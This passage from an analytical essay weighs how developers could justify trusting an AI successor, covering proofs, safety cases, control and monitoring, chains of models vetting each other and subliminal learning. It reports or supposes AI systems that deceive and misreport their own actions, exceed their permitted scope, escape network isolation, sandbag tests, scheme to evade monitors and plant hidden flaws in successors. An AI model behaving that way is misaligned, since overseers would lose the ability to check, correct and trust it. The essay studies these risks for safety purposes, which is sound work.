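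An everyday case shows what self-trust means here. A detective is waiting for a test result that is equally likely to come out either way. One result would put her confidence that Miss Scarlet is guilty at 90%, and the other would put it at 10%. Her confidence today should be the average, 50%. If she expected to be at 70% tomorrow on average, she should already be at 70%. A logical inductor approaches the same relation between its present and future estimates of a quantity *X*:

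E_now(*X*) ≈ E_now(E_later(*X*)).

A logical inductor changes its beliefs through further calculation as well as new facts, so its trust in its later beliefs amounts to trust in its own future reasoning. Roughly, if it supposes that its later self will give a statement a probability above 90%, then under that supposition it gives the statement at least about 90% now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that the present inductor has only limited-precision access to those later beliefs. Exact access would allow paradoxes, such as a sentence that is true only if the later self gives it a probability below 50%.

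Logical induction has large gaps as a basis for approving M2. Its guarantees concern the long run, with no deadline for when they must hold, and the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The inductor's later self also runs the same procedure as its earlier self, whereas M2 would be a new design. Most importantly, the theorem is about the accuracy of beliefs, and M2 could have very accurate beliefs and use them to pursue something its creator would strongly object to.

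### Attempts to include goals and decisions

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that have goals and choose whatever has the highest expected utility. They define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance to modify the other, it would not prefer to do so. The definition applies to a system and its future self, to an AI and its successor, and to people and an AI.

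Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action you would have wanted to commit to before you learned what situation you were in. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the world is "fair", meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. The proof takes only a few lines, because the agent could have planned from the start to behave in whatever way it would behave after modifying itself. They find the result unsatisfying because no powerful agent could settle every decision in advance, and because the result involves no trust in later decisions that the agent cannot foresee.

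In a more realistic version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time, but it can then fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that must press a red or a green button, forgets its choice and must choose again. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and it would have reason to modify itself into a better planner. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such failures don't happen. They also assume that each self-modification changes the agent's response in only one situation, and that the agent knows which rule it will use to make later choices.

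With one more assumption, they prove that this agent too has no strict preference for modifying itself. They concede that the assumption is very strong, because the agent must know how good its best later action will be before it knows what that action is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. The assumption nearly restores the foresight that a creator lacks. An unsigned mathematical note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, shows that a small error in the agent's estimate of how good that action will be produces only an equally small error in the conclusion. But for the conclusion to become exact, the agent's errors must shrink towards zero for all the self-modifications it might consider.

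These theorems show that an agent would not change how it makes decisions, but they don't show that its decisions are good. A harmful agent could satisfy every assumption and preserve its harmful goal. Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice.

Demski has since turned to a case closer to M2. A 2026 profile, *Abram Demski*, by MATS (which trains AI safety researchers) describes a model with two logical inductors, one for human scientific and philosophical progress and one for progress by AI. The research it describes concerns when one inductor should trust the other. A later version says that the work would produce relevant advice for AI engineering if it goes well.

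*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Löbian obstacle rules out full certification and proposes approximate trust in a successor's behaviour over a limited simulated period instead. This makes the mathematics manageable, but M2 could behave well throughout that period and badly afterwards, and the main reason for wanting a proof was to establish trust in the long-term chain of successors.

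### Goals, networks and the world outside the proof

Every proof so far has started from an exact statement of the goal, and nobody knows how to write one for "M2 acts in people's interests". Soares and Fallenstein show that even a simple goal is hard to specify exactly, using the example of a system rated by how much diamond its actions leave in the world. Diamond could be defined by its arrangement of atoms, but the system's model of the world may not contain atoms, or may describe them with quantum mechanics, and someone must identify which parts of that model represent diamond. A proof about an approximate goal applies only to the approximation. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a result in which a system's score on its true objective falls because of the gap between that objective and a measurable stand-in, even though the system never modifies its goals.

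Supporters of proof can reply that a developer should prove narrower properties, such as "no program inside this computer can write to that disk". That property is exact, and proving it would rule out some disasters whatever M2's goals are. This is a good reply, but proving a list of narrow properties does not prove general safety, and someone has to judge, without proof, that the list is long enough.

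Neural networks are also hard to prove safe. The agents in the tiling model act only on proofs, so a creator can reason about them by reasoning about their theory, but M2 would act on learned judgement stored in its weights. Researchers can prove some narrow facts about networks, for example that no change below a certain size to a given picture will alter the label a network assigns to it, but they have no comparable way to state, let alone prove, that a network is honest. A developer could leave the network unproved and treat it like the suggester, whose proposals take effect only if a separate checker accepts the accompanying proof. This works for a change to a program with an exact specification. But M2 may have no proof to supply for a decision about which research direction to pursue, and the checker would block much of the work M2 was built to do.

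A proof that a successor is safe is only as reliable as its description of the world. Hibbard objects that an agent must assume some probabilities for how its surroundings behave and whether its memory is reliable, so its proofs about those surroundings are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Soares and Fallenstein describe an evolutionary search program that was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It instead used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. They use this example to show that tests in a simplified setting are not enough, but it also applies to proofs about simplified models. A proof about a model of the board that left out radio waves could have been flawless and still failed to predict what the circuit did.

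Hibbard's conclusion goes too far if it means that proof adds nothing. Even when a proof rests on doubtful assumptions about hardware, it rules out errors in the reasoning from those assumptions. It also lists the assumptions, so engineers know what to check.

Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" build on this point but allow the proof to set a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general scheme, which has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. If each generation is proved to have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, for example, the chance of any failure over 1,000 generations is at most 1%, whether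 or not the failures are independent.

Such limits would let a developer decide how much total risk to accept over a long chain of successors, which no proof of perfect safety could realistically allow. But they still depend on a model of the world. If the model leaves out a way for M2 to influence its staff, the true risk may be far above the proven limit, and every later generation that relies on the same model will share the error.

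### What the developer would have to prove about M2

The developer would first need an exact condition for M2 to satisfy, and a model of everything M2 could affect, including its hardware, the staff who read its messages and outsiders who might attack it. The Löbian obstacle need not stop the staff from approving M2, because they can reason with a stronger theory than any M2 uses. They can do the same for M3 and M4, as long as they keep making the decisions themselves. The obstacle becomes pressing when M1 acts alone, or when the staff want to use a single proof to approve M2 and everything it later builds.

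Timing is also awkward. A proof offered before pretraining would have to cover every network that the training might produce. The developer could instead wait and prove that the one finished network is safe, but M2 would already exist by then, so the proof could only support a decision to use it.

M1 could help search for the proof, and a simple checker could confirm that the proof is valid, but not that it proves the right statement. Soares and Fallenstein warn that it is risky to delegate a crucial task before people have a solid theoretical understanding of it. Proving that M2 is safe is such a task until someone defines "safe".

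No existing method comes close to proving this for a large neural network, so a developer that applied the standard in full would not build M2 for the foreseeable future. The developer could sensibly demand proof for smaller parts of the project, such as the program that controls which files M2 can open. The staff would still have to establish by other means that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes and that nobody will give M2 the password.

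## The view that a developer should make a safety case at each stage

A developer that cannot prove M2 safe could instead make a safety case before each stage of building and using it, and stop at any stage where the case fell short. A safety case argues from evidence that the risk is low enough, and other people examine the argument. Engineers already do this for airliners and nuclear reactors, which people build and run although nobody has proved that an airliner will never crash or that a reactor will never leak.

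*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them. The method puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the approach in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer should be able to explain why its system is safe enough to develop or deploy. If M2's tests are inconclusive, the developer does not yet have an adequate explanation, so it waits.

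The worse a harm would be, the less likely it must be. The International Civil Aviation Organization applies this rule using a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of severity. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same approach for AI, where the harms might range from tens of deaths to people's complete loss of power over their own future.

The comparison with aviation has limits. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, head of the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, points out that aviation learnt through accidents and urges AI companies not to wait for a catastrophe of their own. Aircraft engineers can draw on a century of failures and on well-understood physics, while M2's developer would have a few years of experience with weaker systems. Aviation shows that people can make sound decisions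 without certainty, but that is no reason to expect as much confidence about M2 as about a new airliner.

### From claim to evidence

Clymer and colleagues divide making a safety case into six steps. Suppose the developer wants to start M2's reinforcement learning on an isolated group of computers. First, it describes exactly what it proposes to run, including the monitoring software and the staff. Second, it lists the particular outcomes to rule out, because "no catastrophe" is too vague. Third, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders cannot steal the weights. Fourth, it divides the whole system into parts small enough to study, such as one copy of M2 together with its monitor. Fifth, it argues that each part is unlikely to cause any of the outcomes alone. Sixth, it argues that the parts are unlikely to cause them together.

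One branch of the case might look like this:

- **Claim:** M2 will not copy its weights to an outside computer during training.
- **Argument:** To do so, M2 would have to find a way out and use it before anyone stopped the run. It is unlikely to manage either.
- **Evidence:** Specialists and the developer's strongest existing models tried to get out and failed. In drills, staff stopped the run quickly.
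- **Assumptions:** The attackers tried everything M2 would think of, nobody on the staff will help M2, and the system under test was the one that M2 will run on.

A safety case differs from a folder of test results because it includes an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example of an AI safety case that offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two.

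Some safety cases attach probabilities to their claims. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of a limit on the chance of catastrophe over a stated period. If a developer shows that each of four catastrophic outcomes has at most a 0.03% chance, it has shown only that the total chance is at most 0.12%. That doesn't establish that the total is within the limit, even though each outcome is within it individually.

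The last of the six steps is easy to neglect. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as a swarm, and a developer who examined one agent at a time for its safety case could easily have missed what the agents might do together.

### Four arguments, and how M2 would weaken them

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for safety into four categories: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. They expect developers to rely on them roughly in that order as systems grow more capable.

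A developer making an inability argument tries to show that a system could not cause the harm even if nobody restrained it. A team of specialists lists the ways the system might do it and designs simpler tasks that any of those ways would require. They then train the system specifically on those tasks. If it still fails, it presumably cannot do the harder thing either. This reasoning holds only if the training has drawn out everything the system can do. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats a single measurement of ability as a minimum, because better tools and techniques may later bring out more. For M2, the argument would be weakest where it matters most, because the developer is building M2 to outdo people at AI research and so can hardly argue that it would be unable to interfere with research.

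In a control argument, the developer accepts that M2 could do harm if it were free to, but tries to show that barriers and monitoring would stop it. The developer assumes the worst about M2's intentions, so it does not need to know what they are, which is a great advantage when a system's aims came out of training. But the specialists who test the barriers must find attacks as good as M2's. The better M2 is at finding attacks, the less evidence the specialists' failure to get through provides that M2 would fail too. The developer could use M2 itself as the attacker, but M2 might deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

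OpenAI's framework defines three tiers for loss of control. At the highest, the model surpasses the most expert people at most complex projects and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion of human control. A safety case that relied on monitoring would, by definition, fail for such a model.

The arithmetic also shows how much depends on the quality of the attackers:

P(harm) = P(M2 attempts it) × P(the barriers fail, if M2 attempts it).

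If both figures on the right are 1%, the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000. But if the 1% for the barriers was based on attackers much weaker than M2, and M2 would actually get through half the time, the chance of harm is 1 in 200.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that M2 could cause harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. This could in principle hold for a system of any ability, but the developer must show that good behaviour in tests will continue in use. Clymer and colleagues worry about rare inputs that trigger catastrophic behaviour. If one task in a million does so, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of including one, yet a system that performs ten million tasks will meet about ten. Scheming is even harder to detect, since a model waiting for a good opportunity will behave well in every test it recognises. Clymer and colleagues think that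 ruling out scheming will probably take fundamental advances in research.

A deference argument relies on other AI systems' judgement that M2 is safe. The developer has to show that these advisers judge safety at least as reliably as human experts do, and that they consistently give their best judgement. The developer therefore needs a trustworthiness argument for the advisers before it can use their opinion of M2.

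Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen specific versions of these arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would extend to very powerful systems. None earned full marks on all three. Monitoring was among the highest rated, along with having the model reason in steps that people can read. Both require that people, or systems they trust, can still follow what M2 is doing.

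### The rules that companies have set themselves

Companies began with capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which stated safeguards become compulsory. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early policies and found that they set conditions for halting development if a developer's safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made AI self-improvement one of three areas with two thresholds each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies this requirement even if the company has no plans to deploy the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.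 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also included safety cases in their frameworks. In the 2025 versions, Anthropic set a threshold for automated research at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and Google DeepMind set one at the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. M2 would probably cross both thresholds.

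Thresholds do not settle what to do when measurements are unclear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cases in which the company treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The company must also record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning. This record makes some of the assumptions visible, which helps if one later turns out to be false.

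After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI applied similar caution to training. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI said it was keeping its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs established "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

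On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* turned this into a general principle. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" rather than an immediate requirement, and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity appears at each new level of capability.

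The guidelines call for evidence on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The training team should check for faulty tasks that reward cheating, isolate the model from systems it does not need, and monitor its actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set the rates of recognition that would block progress.

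OpenAI's recommendations are unusually specific about who decides whether a training run goes ahead. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the team that wrote the safety documentation must look for flaws in it and write a dissent giving an independent view of the risk, and the training team must respond. The documentation then goes to a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If staff do not respond to a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. A newly discovered weakness that might invalidate the documentation should trigger plans to pause every affected run. At the time of the article, OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice.

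The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI described reviews across a model's life in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). OpenAI divides that life into research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to reach the next stage. During research, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. A model needs wider access once staff use it for practical work, so the company then relies more on alignment and other controls.

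OpenAI is vaguer here about who signs off than the September guidelines, which give three named roles a veto each. It says that the Safety Advisory Group may review its conclusions about whether the protections are sufficient, and that the board committee may oversee them, but it doesn't specify which decisions the advisory group must review.

A containment claim had already failed. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a research model in training got around OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since described a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Clymer and colleagues had recommended that auditors keep checking whether a safety case holds and withdraw approval once new evidence undermines it. OpenAI's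 pause roughly matched this recommendation, although the company was auditing itself.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed an industry-wide rule. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria at the first level would focus on whether people could still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found monitoring harder as capability rises. The levels would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning could therefore make M2 much better at research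 without the improvement showing in its perplexity score.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

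OpenAI made this decision itself, based on its own tests, which is good evidence that an internal review can stop a release even at a company under heavy pressure to ship. A model that misreports its own actions would also be a poor choice for building a successor, because staff would learn about the successor partly from that model's reports.

The case was easier than M2's would be, however. Altman told CNBC that the model would not have been good for users, so the company's commercial interests and safety concerns favoured the same decision. The decision would be harder if customers loved a model but the developer could not show that it was safe. The tests also caught GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaving, but the results might have looked better if the model had been better at deception.

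Requiring each model to be at least as honest as the last, as in the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, prevents a gradual decline in honesty, but the same rate of dishonesty becomes more dangerous as models gain ability and access. Staff may be able to cope if M1 hides one mistake in a thousand, but if M2 hides mistakes at the same rate while designing M3, a single hidden mistake may be enough to spoil M3. A safety case for M2 would therefore have to show that M2's rate of deception was low enough for the work it would do, regardless of M1's rate.

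OpenAI stopped the release but hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. Reusing the base model is reasonable if the faults came from the training that followed it. But a developer that keeps retraining a model until it passes the tests may end up with one that has only learned to pass them. The developer should therefore report in its safety case how many attempts failed and what it changed each time.

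### Judging one's own case

The company that writes the safety case usually wants approval to proceed. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) called for ways to hold developers accountable when they wrongly conclude that a dangerous system needs only light safeguards. David Robinson, who helped to draft OpenAI's preparedness framework and has since left the company, thinks that better rules alone won't fix the problem. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging 80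 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

OpenAI replies that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and its record in August and September supports this. Its vetoes and written dissents make it harder for one enthusiastic executive to push a run through, but everyone with a veto works for the company. In July 2026, Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported that OpenAI had placed its safety department under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the change as giving safety engineers a say much earlier in development. That is a benefit, but the head of safety may now have to veto a run that their own manager wants. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that outside assessors have begun work that OpenAI describes as complementing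 its safety cases.

A safety case can omit a danger even when its author is honest. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warns that safety arguments often omit important dangers and that assessors may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern after investigating the crash of a British military Nimrod aircraft. As a rough illustration, suppose the estimated chance of catastrophe in M2's case is 0.01%, but there is a 1% chance that the case is badly wrong and the true figure is 20%. The overall chance is then about 0.21%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the case is wrong. More tests of the dangers the case already covers would barely reduce that figure.

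Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that focus on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewing both, with outside experts arguing against the system as though it were on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors never meant them to be used alongside safety cases. This shows that Clymer and colleagues misread their source, but not that an organised opposing argument is a bad idea. OpenAI's dissent report applies much the same idea inside the company. It can reveal a danger that the training team forgot, but probably not one that only M2 would identify.

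### What gets lost in borrowing the method

Feakins and colleagues make the more basic complaint that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In established industries, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and lasts until the system goes out of service. Most of the AI work they reviewed concentrates on deployment, when a developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but their confidence comes partly from the decisions they made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm.

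If this is right, the argument from aviation and nuclear power is much weaker, because a method's good record in one field is weak evidence for a different method with the same name. Feakins and colleagues call the likely result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer had already decided.

OpenAI's 2026 rules address part of the complaint. They cover the training data, the grading and the isolation of the model, all of which shape a system before anyone tests the finished version. But separate documents for reinforcement learning and deployment may produce the fragmentation that Feakins and colleagues warn about in their criticism of proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case". The developer needs to make a separate decision at each stage, but it could base them all on one safety case that it adds to as evidence arrives. Staff deciding whether to release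 M2 would then still see any problem with the pretraining data.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases are useful. Feakins and colleagues report his view that safety cases make developers think less well, and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both could be right, since a team that starts with its conclusion will tend to look for supporting evidence, while one that only collects results may never ask what they show overall. A sensible precaution is for staff to write down, before testing M2, which results would make them stop.

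### The case the developer would have to make for M2

The great practical advantage of making the safety case in stages is that each version has to hold only until the next review. Before pretraining M2, the developer has to show only that a network which has not yet learned to carry out long tasks, and which runs on isolated computers, is unlikely to do serious harm before that review. The inability argument might still work at that point.

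Reinforcement learning would weaken that argument week by week as M2 learned to act. The developer would have to test M2 at intervals and pause training when it reached a preset level of ability, until the staff had updated the safety case. The developer would also have to rely increasingly on control, until M2 was better than the staff at finding weaknesses in computer systems.

The most important permission is to let M2 help build M3, and OpenAI's three stages include no separate review for it. A model that has passed the review for internal deployment may already be doing employees' practical work, and at an AI company much of that work is building models. A safety case for this step would have to rule out outcomes that earlier versions of the case could leave out, such as M2 planting a fault in M3's training that nobody finds. OpenAI lists the ability to insert hidden flaws that survive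 expert review as an example of its middle tier for loss of control, so the company already takes this possibility seriously in models less capable than M2.

The staff already cannot keep up with M1's work, so they could not check all of M2's work on M3. The case for M2 would also need evidence that M1's tests of M2 were sound. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The case for M2 would therefore depend increasingly on whether the staff had good reason to believe M1.

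## The view that each generation should vet the next

If the staff cannot judge M2 without M1's help, they might base the decision on M1's judgement. Supporters of this view accept that people cannot assess a far more capable system, but argue that a trusted system only slightly weaker than it might be able to. People would vet M1, M1 would then be trusted to vet M2, and M2 to vet M3, so nobody would have to assess a system far more capable than themselves.

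### From Armstrong's chain to iterated amplification

Stuart Armstrong proposed an early version of this view in *Chaining God* (2008). He imagined a "chain" of progressively less intelligent minds running from a vastly superhuman AI down to people, with checks on the AI's trustworthiness at each step. The AI would work out where a given moral system would lead, and people would decide whether the result was acceptable. Armstrong thought people were clueless at predicting such consequences but good at judging them. In a seminar abstract, he said that an incremental approach would reduce the hard problem of making AI friendly to the "somewhat easier problem of trust".

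The Alignment Forum's *AGI Chaining* summarises a proposal for a chain of AI systems in which each vets the next. If any system declares itself untrustworthy, or another system in the chain accuses it, the chain gathers diagnostic information and the process restarts from scratch. It also restarts if the chain passes its checks and then behaves badly. Progress is slow, because each system may improve on its creator only as far as the creator can still understand it. According to the summary, "we're probably doomed" if the chain breaks without anyone noticing, since no rule helps in that case.

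Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, turned a similar idea into a training method, which *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes. A person trains an assistant, A[0], to imitate them. A[0] is no cleverer than the person, but it is faster and can run as many copies. By splitting a problem among the copies, the person can make better decisions than they could alone. The next assistant, A[1], learns to reproduce this team's decisions quickly. The person then works with copies of A[1], and the new team trains A[2].

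Each system in Armstrong's chain has to judge something cleverer than itself, whereas the teacher in Christiano's method is a slow team that should be more capable than its pupil. To vet M2 in a similar way, the developer could have a thousand copies of M1 spend weeks on separate parts of the question, instead of asking one copy for its opinion. But this works only if the question divides into parts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network, which divides into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. It is less clear how to divide the question of what M2 will pursue once it has more power.

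The method also works only if alignment survives both the teamwork and the imitation. OpenAI tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, with an algorithm standing in for the person. The method did about as well as training directly on correct answers. This showed that a system can learn to solve large problems from the solutions to small ones, but it didn't test whether alignment survives, because such problems give a system no opportunity to pursue aims of its own.

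A model's good behaviour may also depend on its limited abilities, and so be a poor guide to what its successor should inherit. Suppose M1 always asks permission before using a new computer, but only because it rarely gets far without help. Its successor M2, with the same motives and more ability, might stop asking. M1 therefore has to judge how M2 would behave with abilities M1 has never had, and whether M2 would judge M3 as carefully.

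### Redwood Research's conditions for deference

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes in detail what AI systems would have to be like before people deferred to them. Deferring means leaving safety research, the building of successors and strategic decisions almost wholly to AI systems. Redwood says that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. If developers cannot get that time, it thinks deferring is probably the best option.

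The AIs must not be scheming, and they must be competent and careful at work that people can hardly check, such as deciding when it is safe to increase capability. Redwood suggests that they should match top human experts in safety research, and that a reasonable baseline for their alignment is a group of "relatively virtuous safety researchers". They would have to accept correction and shutdown throughout. Redwood imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies running for months at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that rate, each copy would do more than 12 years of work in three months, so good behaviour in an afternoon's test would be weak evidence.

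Redwood hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a range of starting points from which even imperfect AIs would make each successor better aligned, wiser and more competent than the last. The researcher who wrote the post is fairly confident that something like this exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. The researcher also guesses, without measurements to support the figure, that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers.

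Redwood recommends handing over to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed, rather than waiting for more capable ones that might give better advice, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme, people can oversee their training more easily, and control measures are more likely to contain them. Redwood dismisses the objection that these AIs would be too slow. It argues that people will need months to prepare for the handover, so it matters little whether the AIs then work 20 or 500 times faster than people. The first AIs can also study at length whether to hand over to stronger ones.

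Even the minimum capability needed for deference may be dangerous. A Redwood researcher concedes that deference might require AIs to learn from limited experience as efficiently as the best human experts do. An AI with that skill could train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime and might quickly become superhuman. The researcher tentatively guesses that deference doesn't require such efficient learning.

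Redwood proposes several kinds of test:

- **Known fields.** The AI works on a subject that experts understand well, such as string theory, after its developer has removed the relevant results from its training data. The experts compare its progress with what people actually found.
- **Unpublished research.** The AI tries to reproduce or improve on findings that safety organisations, including MIRI, have never released.
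- **Traps.** The AI gets an easy chance to do something forbidden, such as cheating to obtain a high score.
- **Long trials.** If the AIs are going to work alone for five months, a one-month trial at 50 times human speed would cover about four years of work.

The long trial would be hard to assess because people might need years to check four years of conceptual research. Redwood therefore also suggests training versions of a model under better and worse oversight and comparing them on tasks that people can check with effort. If behaviour deteriorates sharply as oversight weakens, the developer should expect worse behaviour on tasks that nobody can check. If the quality of oversight makes little difference, the developer has more reason to trust the model on those tasks. This is still an extrapolation, and Redwood doubts that the results will be clear-cut.

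All these tests assume that the AI isn't trying to beat them. Redwood says that people must first rule out scheming by some other means. Its tests could therefore show whether an honest M1 is competent enough to vet M2, but not whether M1 is honest.

### Fifty steps at 98%

If each generation has an independent 0.98 probability of passing the intended goals on to the next, the chance that the goals survive *n* steps is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 0.82 for ten steps and 0.36 for fifty. For the goals to have a 90% chance of surviving fifty steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

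Smaller steps improve the odds only if halving the gap between generations cuts the risk of failure at each step by more than half. If the developer splits each of ten steps in two, and the risk at each falls from 2% to 1%, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, which is about the same as for the original ten. A larger reduction in risk is plausible, since a judge may catch nearly everything in a system very close to its own level, but the case for passing trust up in small steps depends on that reduction.

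Generations from one developer are also likely to share blind spots, because they learn from similar data and graders, and partly from each other's work. If three reviewers each miss one serious fault in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one fault in a thousand. If they share the same blind spot, all three will miss the same tenth of faults, and the second and third reviewers will catch nothing that the first missed.

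A shared flaw also changes how to read the 98%. If the 2% is the chance of a single mistake in the developer's methods that spoils either every step or none, the chance of surviving fifty steps is still 98%. But that estimate is worth very little if it came from the verdicts of models that share the flaw.

The calculation also assumes that lost goals are never recovered. If a faulty generation instead has a 20% chance of producing a sound successor, the chance that the fiftieth generation is sound is about 91%, and it barely falls after that. Even a modest ability to repair faults therefore matters more than a small improvement at each step, provided that no faulty generation does irreversible harm first.

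In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Christiano gave a reason to expect such repairs. An agent usually prefers successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences is likely to persist. A corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction, prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if it has partly misunderstood them. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* replies that the "basin" is an abstract description of engineers finding problems, understanding them and designing fixes. If so, the 20% repair rate depends on how good the checker is at finding faults. A scheming generation would hide its faults, which could push that rate towards zero and the odds back towards 0.36.

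### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even if M1 makes no mistakes as a judge, it could also pass a flaw to M2 through the data it writes for M2's training. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits by training on its output, even when the output appears unrelated to those traits, an effect known as subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated and extended the work. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, actor or politician, and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out anything that was not a properly formatted list, they trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the results. A control student learned from numbers that the model had written without the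 instruction. In the most striking case, a student based on the Qwen model named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. A simple statistical classifier could hardly tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's.

The effect was uneven. The Ministral model barely changed, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after learning from teacher models that favoured those animals.

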